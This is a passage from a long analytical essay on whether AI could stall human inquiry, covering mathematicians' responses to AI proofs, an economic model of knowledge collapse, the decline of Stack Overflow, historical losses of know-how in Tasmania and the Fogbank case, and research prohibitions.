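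Others describe a loss that has little to do with jobs. For Yates, it was like waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window had vanished overnight. But Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, writing before the Riemann proof, found the responses on mathematics blogs "generally positive and encouraging". McBurnett quotes advice to young mathematicians from Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT: "There is no race with AI to win". They compare theorems to gold in a city that strangers with a philosopher's stone have just entered. Once anyone can make gold it stops working as money, and they expect mathematicians to earn recognition for understanding and teaching instead. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and notes that his views are older than that.)

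All of this is testimony, mostly from established mathematicians, and the people who write essays about AI may not be typical. Weinreich also reports that about 8,000 people have endorsed a September statement by Fields Medalists that describes a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, and that the new Association for Human Mathematics had some 700 members within weeks. These figures show that many people are worried, but not that anyone has left.

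Enrolment, hiring and funding figures would be better evidence, but it is too early to learn much from them. Most students who started doctorates in autumn 2026 had applied the previous winter, before the unit distance result, and universities plan posts and budgets well ahead. The first students to apply with the Riemann proof in mind will mostly start in autumn 2027. Even then, a fall in applications could have other causes, such as cuts to research funding.

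In Yao's model of learning, people keep practising if something they care about depends on a test taken without AI. Weinreich's proposals would create such tests. Departments would reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and journals would let anyone who demonstrated full command of a proof become its co-owner, even years after publication. Tao's expert-level talk could serve the same purpose if the audience asks hard questions. None of these schemes is widely used, so it's unclear whether they would keep young people in the field.

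### What has stalled so far

Total knowledge of mathematics is growing faster than it has in living memory. Human understanding is growing too, but more slowly. Tao mentions dozens of AI-generated proofs on a website for Erdős's problems, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. Pagel describes OpenAI's hundreds of results as mostly unintelligible to people, and just under half came with Lean proofs. The Riemann proof got shorter versions, guides and an interactive map within ten days because the hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics, but few people will do that work for a minor lemma in combinatorics.

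A backlog of unexplained proofs doesn't stall mathematics as long as some people have the training to follow them, since they can return to a stored proof at any time. The supply of students therefore matters more than how quickly the proofs are explained.

People haven't stopped doing research either, and AI has made some of it much faster. Alpöge chose the problem and guided Claude through repeated attempts. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

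It's less clear how much of the thinking mathematicians will still do themselves. AI wrote most of the Riemann guides under human direction, and Weinreich notes that even Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample reported ideas that an AI had given him. Weinreich compares this to a novice playing two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but learns little about chess. The comparison is unfair to Tao, who could judge whether the AI's ideas were good and explain them to others. It would fit a later generation better if its members had never solved a hard problem themselves.

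## An economic model in which accurate AI ends human learning

Mathematicians may lose motivation because machines now find results that people used to find, but the incentive to learn could also fade if AI only gave people good advice. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, everybody gains from the advice at first, but then the knowledge people share dwindles until the advice is useless too. The harm requires no misalignment, because the AI is free, honest and as accurate as ever, and nobody makes a mistake by using it.

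### What one person's learning does for others

The model has two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. *Context-specific knowledge* is about one situation, such as a patient's symptoms or how much risk an investor can bear. Each is worth more when combined with the other. A doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't know what the disease does to the body may be unable to treat it.

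People often gain both kinds through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets their software working again and learns something that, if written up, would help strangers. The programmer's reward is mostly the working software. Economists call the benefit to strangers an *externality*, meaning an effect on people who had no part in the decision. Even without AI, this learning externality leads people to learn less than would be best for everyone.

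When an AI agent fixes the bug, the programmer loses most of the reason to investigate it. The programmer is right to accept the help, but the strangers who would have benefited from that investigation get nothing.

### The equations

Each person in the model makes two guesses, one about the general state of the world and one about their own case. A guess is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. *Precision* is one divided by the variance of the error, so a precision of 4 means a typical error of half a unit. A guess with precision *p* is right with probability

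G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. This makes a guess right 68% of the time at a precision of 1 and 95% of the time at 4. A person's expected payoff is

Payoff = v × G(X) + w × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

Here *X* is the precision of general knowledge, which everyone shares, *Y* is the precision of the person's knowledge about their own case, and *e* is their effort. Getting the general guess right is worth *v*, and getting both guesses right is worth an extra *w*, with v + w = 1. Knowing only one's own case is worth nothing. The last term is the burden of effort, and because α is greater than 1, each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the one before.

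Effort and AI advice both improve a person's knowledge of their own case:

Y = b + m × e + τ

The person starts with precision *b*, each unit of effort adds *m*, and the AI's advice adds τ. People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

e^(α−1) = w × m × G(X) × g(Y)

where g(Y) is the rate at which G rises at *Y*. That rate falls as precision grows, so good advice makes further effort less worthwhile. General knowledge has the opposite effect, because a larger G(X) makes it pay to understand one's own case. Nothing in the equation rewards a person for adding to general knowledge, since one person's contribution is too small to affect *X*.

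Each group of people, or cohort, passes general knowledge on to the next. If X′ is what the next cohort inherits,

1/X′ = 1/(X + n × N × e) + d

where *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn and *n* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. The last symbol, *d*, measures how much the world changes between cohorts, for instance because new diseases appear or new software replaces old. If nobody learns anything, the stock shrinks.

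### Two stable outcomes, and how one disappears

Whether a society can recover from knowing very little depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The *elasticity* of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), measures this response. A 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about ε%.

When X is close to zero, G(X) is roughly proportional to √X, so effort is roughly proportional to X^(ε/2). Changes in the world destroy an amount of knowledge proportional to X². If ε is below 4, effort falls more slowly than these losses as the stock shrinks, so a small stock grows back. If ε is above 4, effort falls faster than the losses, and a small stock shrinks toward zero. People then learn little because general knowledge is too poor to make learning worthwhile, and it stays poor because they learn little.

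A large stock of general knowledge can sustain itself even if ε is above 4, because it gives people a reason to learn, and what they learn replaces what goes out of date. Such a society therefore has two stable outcomes, a high level of knowledge and zero, with a tipping point in between.

More accurate AI reduces effort at every level of knowledge. This lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until, at a certain accuracy, the two meet and disappear. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge declines toward zero no matter how much of it a society starts with. Acemoglu and colleagues call this *knowledge collapse*. If ε is below 4, there is no sudden collapse, but general knowledge still shrinks as AI advice becomes more accurate.

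An elasticity of 4 is high. It means if the reward for learning fell by 10%, people would cut their effort by about a third.

### A worked example

The example below is calculated from the paper's equations, but its numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper or from data about any real society. It uses v = 0, w = m = n = b = 1, d = 0.25, N = 10,000 and α = 1.2, which makes the elasticity 5. With these values, the high level of knowledge disappears once τ exceeds about 0.32. Suppose an AI arrives with τ = 1, so that its advice gives people as much information about their own case as they already had.

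| Cohort | General knowledge (X) | Both guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.58 | 60.9% |
| First with AI | 2.58 | 75.1% |
| Second | 1.59 | 66.8% |
| Third | 1.16 | 60.5% |
| Fourth | 0.91 | 55.6% |
| Twenty-first | 0.20 | 29% |

The advice reduces the reward for effort by 57%, so people cut their effort by more than 98%. The first cohort does very well because it has both the AI and the knowledge that earlier cohorts built up. The third cohort does slightly worse than people did before AI, although anyone in it who refused the advice would do even worse.

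If α is 2 instead, which makes the elasticity 1, and nothing else changes, the same AI raises the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%, and it stays there. So the collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that the size of this cut probably varies by occupation. Doctors and engineers face legal liability and have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when a machine gives good answers.

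The collapse in the table is also reversible for a long time. People could switch the AI off and rebuild the stock as long as it was still above the tipping point without AI, which is about X = 0.009 in this example. The stock takes more than 400 cohorts to fall that far. But the model assumes that everyone can still learn as well as before, and the experiments on programmers and pupils give some reason to doubt that.

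### Should AI give worse advice?

Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on *b*, that long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some point and then falls. This is because each improvement in advice helps people less than the last, while general knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. When the elasticity is above 4, the best accuracy is always below the level that causes collapse.

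They therefore suggest that a regulator could add random noise to the AI's advice. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for policymakers, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI that would let people rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy that would protect it.

A regulator would have trouble choosing the cap because the best level depends heavily on the elasticity. In the worked example with an elasticity of 5, the best precision is barely above zero, so the regulator would block nearly all AI advice. With an elasticity of 1, the best precision is about 6. At that level people get their own case right 99% of the time, and a cap would help only by blocking systems that are even more accurate.

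The policy is also hard to defend to the people it affects. A patient would get a vaguer diagnosis than the AI could give so that later patients might have better-informed doctors. The AI would not be doing what that patient wants, though it might be doing what society had agreed on. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* adds that no company gains by making its product worse, and that a global limit would be hard to define and enforce. It describes limits within particular professions as more realistic.

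A more appealing option is to get more people to share what they learn, because a larger *N* always increases welfare in the model. With α = 1.2 and a large population, however, multiplying *N* by ten raises the AI precision that society can tolerate by only about 0.9. AI could help by turning a programmer's one-off fix into a guide that others can use. But when Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that better AI also improves sharing, general knowledge was still gradually lost unless sharing improved fast enough. With α = 1.2, sharing would have to become about twelve times as effective for each extra unit of precision.

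*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. Systems trained on local or specialized data improve learning in every environment the paper considers. Replacing them with one global system leaves people worse informed about at least one thing.

### Other sources of knowledge

In the basic model, all general knowledge is a by-product of people solving their own problems. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider *synthetic data*, meaning knowledge that AI generates without human effort. It adds a fixed amount *s* for each cohort:

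1/X′ = 1/(X + n × N × e + s) + d

If *s* is greater than zero, general knowledge can't fall to zero, because the machines supply some even when people supply none. In the worked example, people contributed about 4.7 units per cohort before AI. If the machines contribute 1 unit, people eventually make the right decision 67% of the time, which is better than before AI. Human learning has nearly ended, with effort down 99%, and general knowledge is lower than before, but the AI's advice more than makes up for both, so most people would have no reason to complain.

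Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to work best where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. This year's mathematical results support this. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites AlphaFold's protein structures as an example of AI producing general knowledge in a natural science, and describes the assumption that AI adds no such knowledge as the basic model's weakest point.

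People could also provide a steady supply of general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no older experts, only cohorts of identical people who learn only for their own immediate benefit. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that humans evolved long lives partly because grandmothers helped to feed and raise the young. Older experts who teach and correct others would keep adding to general knowledge even when beginners had stopped, which has the same effect as *s* in the equation.

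Overlapping generations would delay the collapse by a few decades, but could prevent it only if some young people kept becoming experts, as today's experts once did.

Some people would probably keep learning, because they also learn out of curiosity or to gain the respect of others. In the example, if about a fifth of the population learned as much as before, they would supply the same 1 unit as the machines. The basic model fits professional scientists poorly because their job is to produce general knowledge, and they earn recognition for publishing it. It better describes a doctor or a programmer who learns while dealing with the day's problems.

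The model also fits some subjects better than others. Theorems and laws of nature don't go out of date. If *d* is zero, the stock of general knowledge never shrinks, and AI can only slow its growth. But cohorts in the model inherit everything their predecessors knew without studying it. In reality, each generation has to learn even permanent truths again, so human understanding can decline even when the theorems are preserved in libraries.

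The assumption I find hardest to accept is that advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge.

A patient can take the right pill without knowing any pharmacology, and an AI agent can carry out a whole task by itself. In such cases, decisions would stay good even as human understanding declined.

Other economic arguments are more pessimistic. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that the model leaves out markets, which already pay well for private predictions and poorly for checking and sharing knowledge. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a separate model by Baumann and colleagues, in which people choose between their own effort and an AI that becomes less useful the more they rely on it. Welfare can fall below its pre-AI level in that model too.

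### The emptying of Stack Overflow

Acemoglu and colleagues cite the decline of Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, as evidence that AI is already reducing shared knowledge. The number of questions posted per month fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

AI can't explain all of that, because the decline began years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Users posted about 2.18 million questions in 2016 and 1.34 million in 2022, a fall of 39%. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates a faster decline to June 2020. Many users blame unfriendly moderators, and PPC Land cites research in which 49% of a sample of newcomers' posts met obstacles such as being closed or getting no response. But the site had that reputation for years and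 still attracted more than a million questions annually. After ChatGPT came out, the yearly total fell by 41%, then 49%, then 73%, to 108,981 in 2025. AI is by far the most likely reason for this faster decline.

The often-quoted figure of 25% covers only the first six months. It comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or asked questions it answered badly, as described in an earlier version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023).

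The loss would be small if only trivial questions had disappeared, but the number of advanced questions appears to have fallen too. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions. Among questions about the language Python, basic ones fell from about 33% of the total to 7% within three years of ChatGPT's release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but these are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If Python is typical of the site, users asked about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

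The behavior of the people who stayed gives some support to the point about motives. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users for a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release. Those who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. These users also asked as many questions as before, and more often about new topics. One would expect this of people who care about status or are curious, though the researchers didn't ask them why they took part.

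*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* notes that programmers may also be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents. It proposes a harder test, which is whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing. The basic model's equations hold the AI's accuracy fixed, so this prediction depends on the added assumption that AI needs fresh human knowledge. So far, AI systems have become much better at programming even as Stack Overflow emptied. Programs are easy to test by running them, so programming is one of the fields where synthetic data should work well.

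### Reddit and Wikipedia

Other sites have changed much less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, about subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts increased too little to hide a decline as large as the one an earlier Reddit study reported.

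Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found that trends in different kinds of community were already diverging, at rates comparable to every published estimate of ChatGPT's effect. This casts doubt on the exact 25% figure for Stack Overflow, since its comparison sites may have been following a different trend anyway. But the earlier divergence can't plausibly account for Stack Overflow losing more than nine-tenths of its questions in three years.

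On Wikipedia, AI seems to have affected readers more than writers. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of popular, recently created articles, then compared the articles it imitated well with those it imitated badly. After ChatGPT came out, the well-imitated articles lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others in the first six months after they were created. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that result was only weakly significant, and for older articles there was no clear effect on editing.

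Views of the well-imitated articles hardly changed, so they "lost" views only relative to the other articles, which became more popular. GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so the articles it imitated badly may include many about later events, and those articles could have drawn readers for reasons unrelated to AI.

Studies of Wikipedia as a whole have found little lasting damage. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of the English Wikipedia, found a drop in activity when ChatGPT appeared but no change in the long-term trend on the pages where editors organize their work. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found slightly fewer views of some scientific topics in late 2024 but could not establish whether AI was responsible. Lyu and colleagues suggest that editors may react more slowly than readers. Many editors write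 for their own satisfaction, but some may lose interest once fewer people read their work.

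## Lost know-how, from Tasmania to nuclear weapons: when is a loss permanent?

The knowledge collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues describe stays reversible for a long time only because their model assumes people never get worse at learning. Real societies have also lost know-how, and a few have tried to get it back. Archaeologists have argued for decades about a possible loss in Tasmania that would have lasted thousands of years. US government auditors documented a loss at a nuclear weapons plant that took about eight years to repair.

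### Tasmania after the seas rose

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot from Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and isolated the islanders, 200 km from the mainland. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that they lost their most difficult skills because of this isolation. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon afterwards. When Europeans arrived, they recorded a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

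Henrich's explanation doesn't require anyone to forget anything. In the model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are hard to pick up by watching. But learners also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on β, and now and then someone turns out better than the expert they copied. The next generation then copies that person. If *N* people are learning the skill,

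Change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

A larger group is more likely to include one of these lucky learners, so skill improves only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

For example, if α is five times β, 84 learners are enough to keep a skill from declining. If α is eight times β, it takes about 1,700. Suppose the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the drop Henrich uses as an illustration. The easier skill keeps improving, but the harder one starts to decline, even though everyone tries as hard as before.

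In science, AI could affect both sides of this inequality. *N* would fall if fewer people took up research, and α would rise if beginners spent less time working beside experts. Because the model uses the logarithm of *N*, halving the number of learners reduces the gain per generation by only 0.69β. A large field could shrink a lot without harm, but a technique that only a few laboratories know might already be near its threshold. The model leaves out books and recordings, though, which ought to make copying more accurate.

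### Were the lost skills really the hard ones?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history behind it. They say that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets, building seaworthy bark canoes and performing long songs and dances, which are all harder to learn. If isolation destroyed the most difficult skills first, these skills should have disappeared before bone points did.

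Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn by copying the most skilled. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and when the researchers simulated learning only from parents, population size had no effect. Of eight studies that tested population size against other possible causes, such as environmental risk, only two found that it mattered.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the first formula is multiplied by *p*. Change is slower, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero. This assumes that learning from a parent brings neither a gain nor a loss, which is optimistic. They add that the negative studies counted the people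 in each group, whereas the theory is about how many people share information, including with neighbouring groups. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had himself found that Henrich's model largely held under more cautious assumptions.

Laboratory experiments on group size have had mixed results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who could study two or four earlier paper planes made no progress over the generations, while those who saw only one did. The larger selection may have been too much to remember.

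The mechanism is plausible, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it. Henrich and colleagues left the archaeological objections for a separate paper, and the point about baskets and canoes is strong. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich answers that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate, used bone tools, nets and sewn clothing. Even so, a group can stop using a technique and still be able to relearn it, and the archaeological record looks the same either way.

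### The bomb designers' judgment

In a 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that even a society with writing can lose know-how. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains, they contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can store in documents or computer files.

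The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium, according to the researchers' own summary in The Independent. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

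MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. Making them again would be closer to inventing than to copying. They thought even a permanent ban on tests might have this effect. As weapons age, their parts need replacing, and someone has to judge whether a small change matters. Under a ban, eventually nobody making that judgment would have seen a design through to a full test.

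But people can still reinvent what was lost, and that is easier when they know it can be done. Better tools can also replace some of the lost judgment. In 2000, the computer models at Los Alamos weren't good enough to show whether a substitute for Fogbank, a warhead material, would work like the original. By 2007, the models had improved enough for the government, which was having trouble making Fogbank again, to start developing the substitute.

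### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The US made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for the US Congress, reports that the NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

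The NNSA built a new plant, which opened about a year late, and pieced the process together from historical records. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing an article in a Los Alamos journal, reports that the new material was purer than the old and lacked an impurity that turned out to be essential. If the records had noted this, the new team would presumably have left the impurity in. The engineers changed the process to restore it, and recertified the process in 2008.

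GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the wait. The total is about 2% of the programme's estimated cost in 2009, though it excludes construction of the new plant. The first refurbished warhead was a year late.

In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe. It says that any new production line for a complex material runs into trouble, and that retirements made this one harder. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because one can have a recipe and still not know which of its details matter. GAO also blames management for much of the delay, because the NNSA let work at the pilot plant lapse and postponed the substitute. It quotes the NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead,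 which warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

The case is mostly reassuring for human science. People who lacked the original experts and good records recovered a difficult technique within a decade. But they had a customer who insisted on the material, plenty of money, and a country full of working chemists and engineers. They had lost one process, but they could still investigate why a process fails.

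### How researchers train researchers

Researchers usually pass on that general ability through work. A doctoral student gets a strange measurement and shows it to a supervisor, who suspects a contaminated sample and suggests a way to check. After a few years of this, the student begins to suspect the right things unprompted. The supervisor gets a lot of measurements done cheaply. If an AI system can make the measurements for less, the supervisor loses a practical reason to take on the student, and the student no longer learns by doing that work.

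The economist Enrique Ide modelled this problem in a 2025 paper, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. In Ide's model, novices acquire tacit skills in entry-level jobs and later pass them on. An employer that automates those jobs saves money now but doesn't bear the cost to later generations, who would have learned from the people it didn't hire. Employers therefore automate too much entry-level work. Ide roughly estimates that this could lower the long-run growth of American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. After a century, people would be between 5% and 30% poorer than otherwise. That loss would be serious, but growth would slow rather than stall, and the estimate covers the whole economy rather than science alone. Ide also finds that AI assistants can partly make up for novices' missing experience, although they give novices less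 reason to acquire it.

Junior research positions haven't obviously disappeared so far, but the AI-written dissertations and the physics calculations that agents now do for a few dollars suggest that the work is changing. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that a scientist's role can already shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Those tasks call for an experienced researcher. Today's supervisors learned to recognize bad experiments partly by running bad ones themselves, and nobody knows whether people can learn to supervise research they have never done.

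A break in training would take decades to do its full damage. Someone who finishes a doctorate at 30 can usually teach for another 35 or 40 years, so a university that stopped training researchers today could restart in the 2050s and still find people to teach. Once the last of them retired, students would have to learn from records, machines or each other. The decline could also be gradual. If 1,000 experts trained only 500 successors, and each later generation also halved, about 30 would remain after five generations. By Henrich's formula, the hardest techniques might be at risk of being lost well before then.

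### Reasons to expect a recovery

Later generations would have far more to work from than the Fogbank engineers did. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, welding procedures and drawings from Rocky Flats, a plant that made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons until 1989. A Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine (2026) describes the laboratory's efforts to preserve its staff's knowledge and train newcomers. Future archives could hold video of every experiment, including the failed ones.

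They would also have a permanent AI teacher. In Henrich's formula, a teacher good enough to bring α below 0.577β would lower the threshold below one, so a single learner could maintain a skill. The AI might still lack some of the human experts' tacit knowledge, and what machines had learned from running laboratories might suit robot arms better than human hands. A student could fill many of those gaps by trial and error, as people did the first time.

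Know-how is hard to erase, even on purpose. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, asks how states could make it as hard as possible to go back to nuclear weapons. Besides letting tacit knowledge fade, states would have to break up the network of materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons, change what people think the weapons are for, and set up new forms of governance.

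Bostrom argues that the longer the period one considers, the less likely a civilization is to stay on a plateau throughout it. Suppose a society that has given up research has a 1% chance per century of starting again. The chance that it goes 100,000 years without doing so is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even a small chance of recovery, if it stays steady, makes recovery almost certain over the timescales that matter for an existential catastrophe.

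If the chance of a restart is 10% in the first century and then halves every century, rather than holding steady, the stall has an 81% chance of lasting forever. A permanent stall therefore requires something that keeps reducing the chance of recovery quickly.

Bostrom's argument also applies better to a stall in total knowledge than to one in human inquiry. He considers a civilization whose technology is above the minimum needed for survival but short of full maturity, and thinks it will eventually either fall below that minimum or reach maturity. If machines continue the research, civilization may reach maturity while people discover nothing. His argument gives no reason why people would then have to resume their own research, although they would have a very long time in which they might.

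### What permanence would take

A stall in human inquiry could last indefinitely if people had no way to relearn how to do research, if they did not want to, or if someone prevented them.

The means of recovering lost know-how would be hard to destroy as long as the AI worked. Both the archive and the teacher would have to vanish or become useless, and an aligned AI would have good reason to maintain them if even a few people wanted it to. Human brains could in principle change too. Bostrom lists an irreversible decline in the human gene pool among the things that might block recovery from a collapse, but that has no obvious connection with AI.

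A loss is more plausibly permanent when people have no motive to reverse it. Early European visitors to Tasmania reported that the islanders were astonished at how many fish the newcomers caught, but refused to eat any and were disgusted by the idea. According to Henrich, the islanders' ancestors had eaten a great deal of fish until about 3,800 years ago. If so, the islanders had lost the desire to fish as well as the practice, and watching Europeans fish didn't restore it. (An archaeologist named Bassett suspects that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished.) A society that had never seen a human scientist might similarly regard research as a strange way to find answers that anyone could get by asking an AI.

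But a loss of motive would be permanent only if it reached almost everyone and persisted in every later generation. Children are born curious, and some like to work things out for themselves. Go players kept studying the game after machines surpassed them. A few hundred enthusiasts repeating old experiments with an AI tutor wouldn't amount to an active science, but they could teach others if interest returned. Preventing even this would require satisfying or suppressing their curiosity from an early age. Marchal and colleagues worry about systems that solve problems before anyone has put them into words. Such systems might have this effect, though nobody has shown that they would work so thoroughly.

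It is also unclear whether a loss is permanent if people could start again but never want to. Bostrom's test is whether a flaw can feasibly be repaired, and a society with archives, tutors and free time could feasibly resume research soon. Calling a change infeasible because nobody will ever want it would make every lasting preference a trap, including preferences that people would endorse after careful thought. The case for calling the loss permanent is stronger when people would want to resume research if they understood what they were missing, but something reliably keeps them from understanding it.

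Prevention by force can stop even people who have both the skill and the desire. To be permanent, it needs an authority that survives every attempt to remove it.

### If the AI stops working

The reasoning so far depends on the AI continuing to run. If it failed after people had given up research, total knowledge would stop growing too, and much of it might become unusable. People would then have a very strong reason to relearn, but they would have lost the AI, their best teacher.

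A short breakdown, like a power cut, would mainly endanger patients and others who depend on the system every day. A lasting one would be much worse than Fogbank, because people would have to recover thousands of processes at once without experienced researchers. Some of the processes would depend on each other. For instance, people would need advanced chips to rebuild the AI, but the factories that make those chips may have been designed and run by the AI. Records would help only if people could read them without a machine. A textbook would remain quite useful, but a 17-million-line proof would be of little use to someone learning number theory.

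Still, people first developed science without textbooks, modern instruments or any proof that it was possible. Survivors with even a damaged library would have a large head start. Recovery might take centuries, and a great many people could die in the meantime, but in Bostrom's terms the loss would be an existential catastrophe only if they never recovered. The obstacles to recovery he suggests include the permanent destruction of some critical resource, and a discovery that can't be erased and lets tiny groups bring down civilization. The failure of an AI system doesn't by itself create either obstacle.

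A society can prepare for such a failure fairly cheaply by keeping some people in each field in practice at working without AI. During the W76 delay, part of the $24 million for the idle assembly plant paid to maintain its technicians' skills. Such spending is easy to justify when everyone expects work to resume within a year, but it would be harder to justify year after year if the AI had run without a fault for two centuries.

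## Discovery stopped on purpose: AI-backed limits on research

Prohibition, the fourth route to a stall, doesn't require a bad motive. If some discovery would let any angry person destroy a city, most people would want someone to prevent it, and an aligned AI might be very good at that. The ban could cover one dangerous experiment or a whole science, and it could last a year or indefinitely.

### The urn of inventions

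In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and no one can put a ball back.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough. In that world, Szilard would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the expelled physicists would have wondered why, and some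 would have guessed. Scientists abroad would have found the trick for themselves.

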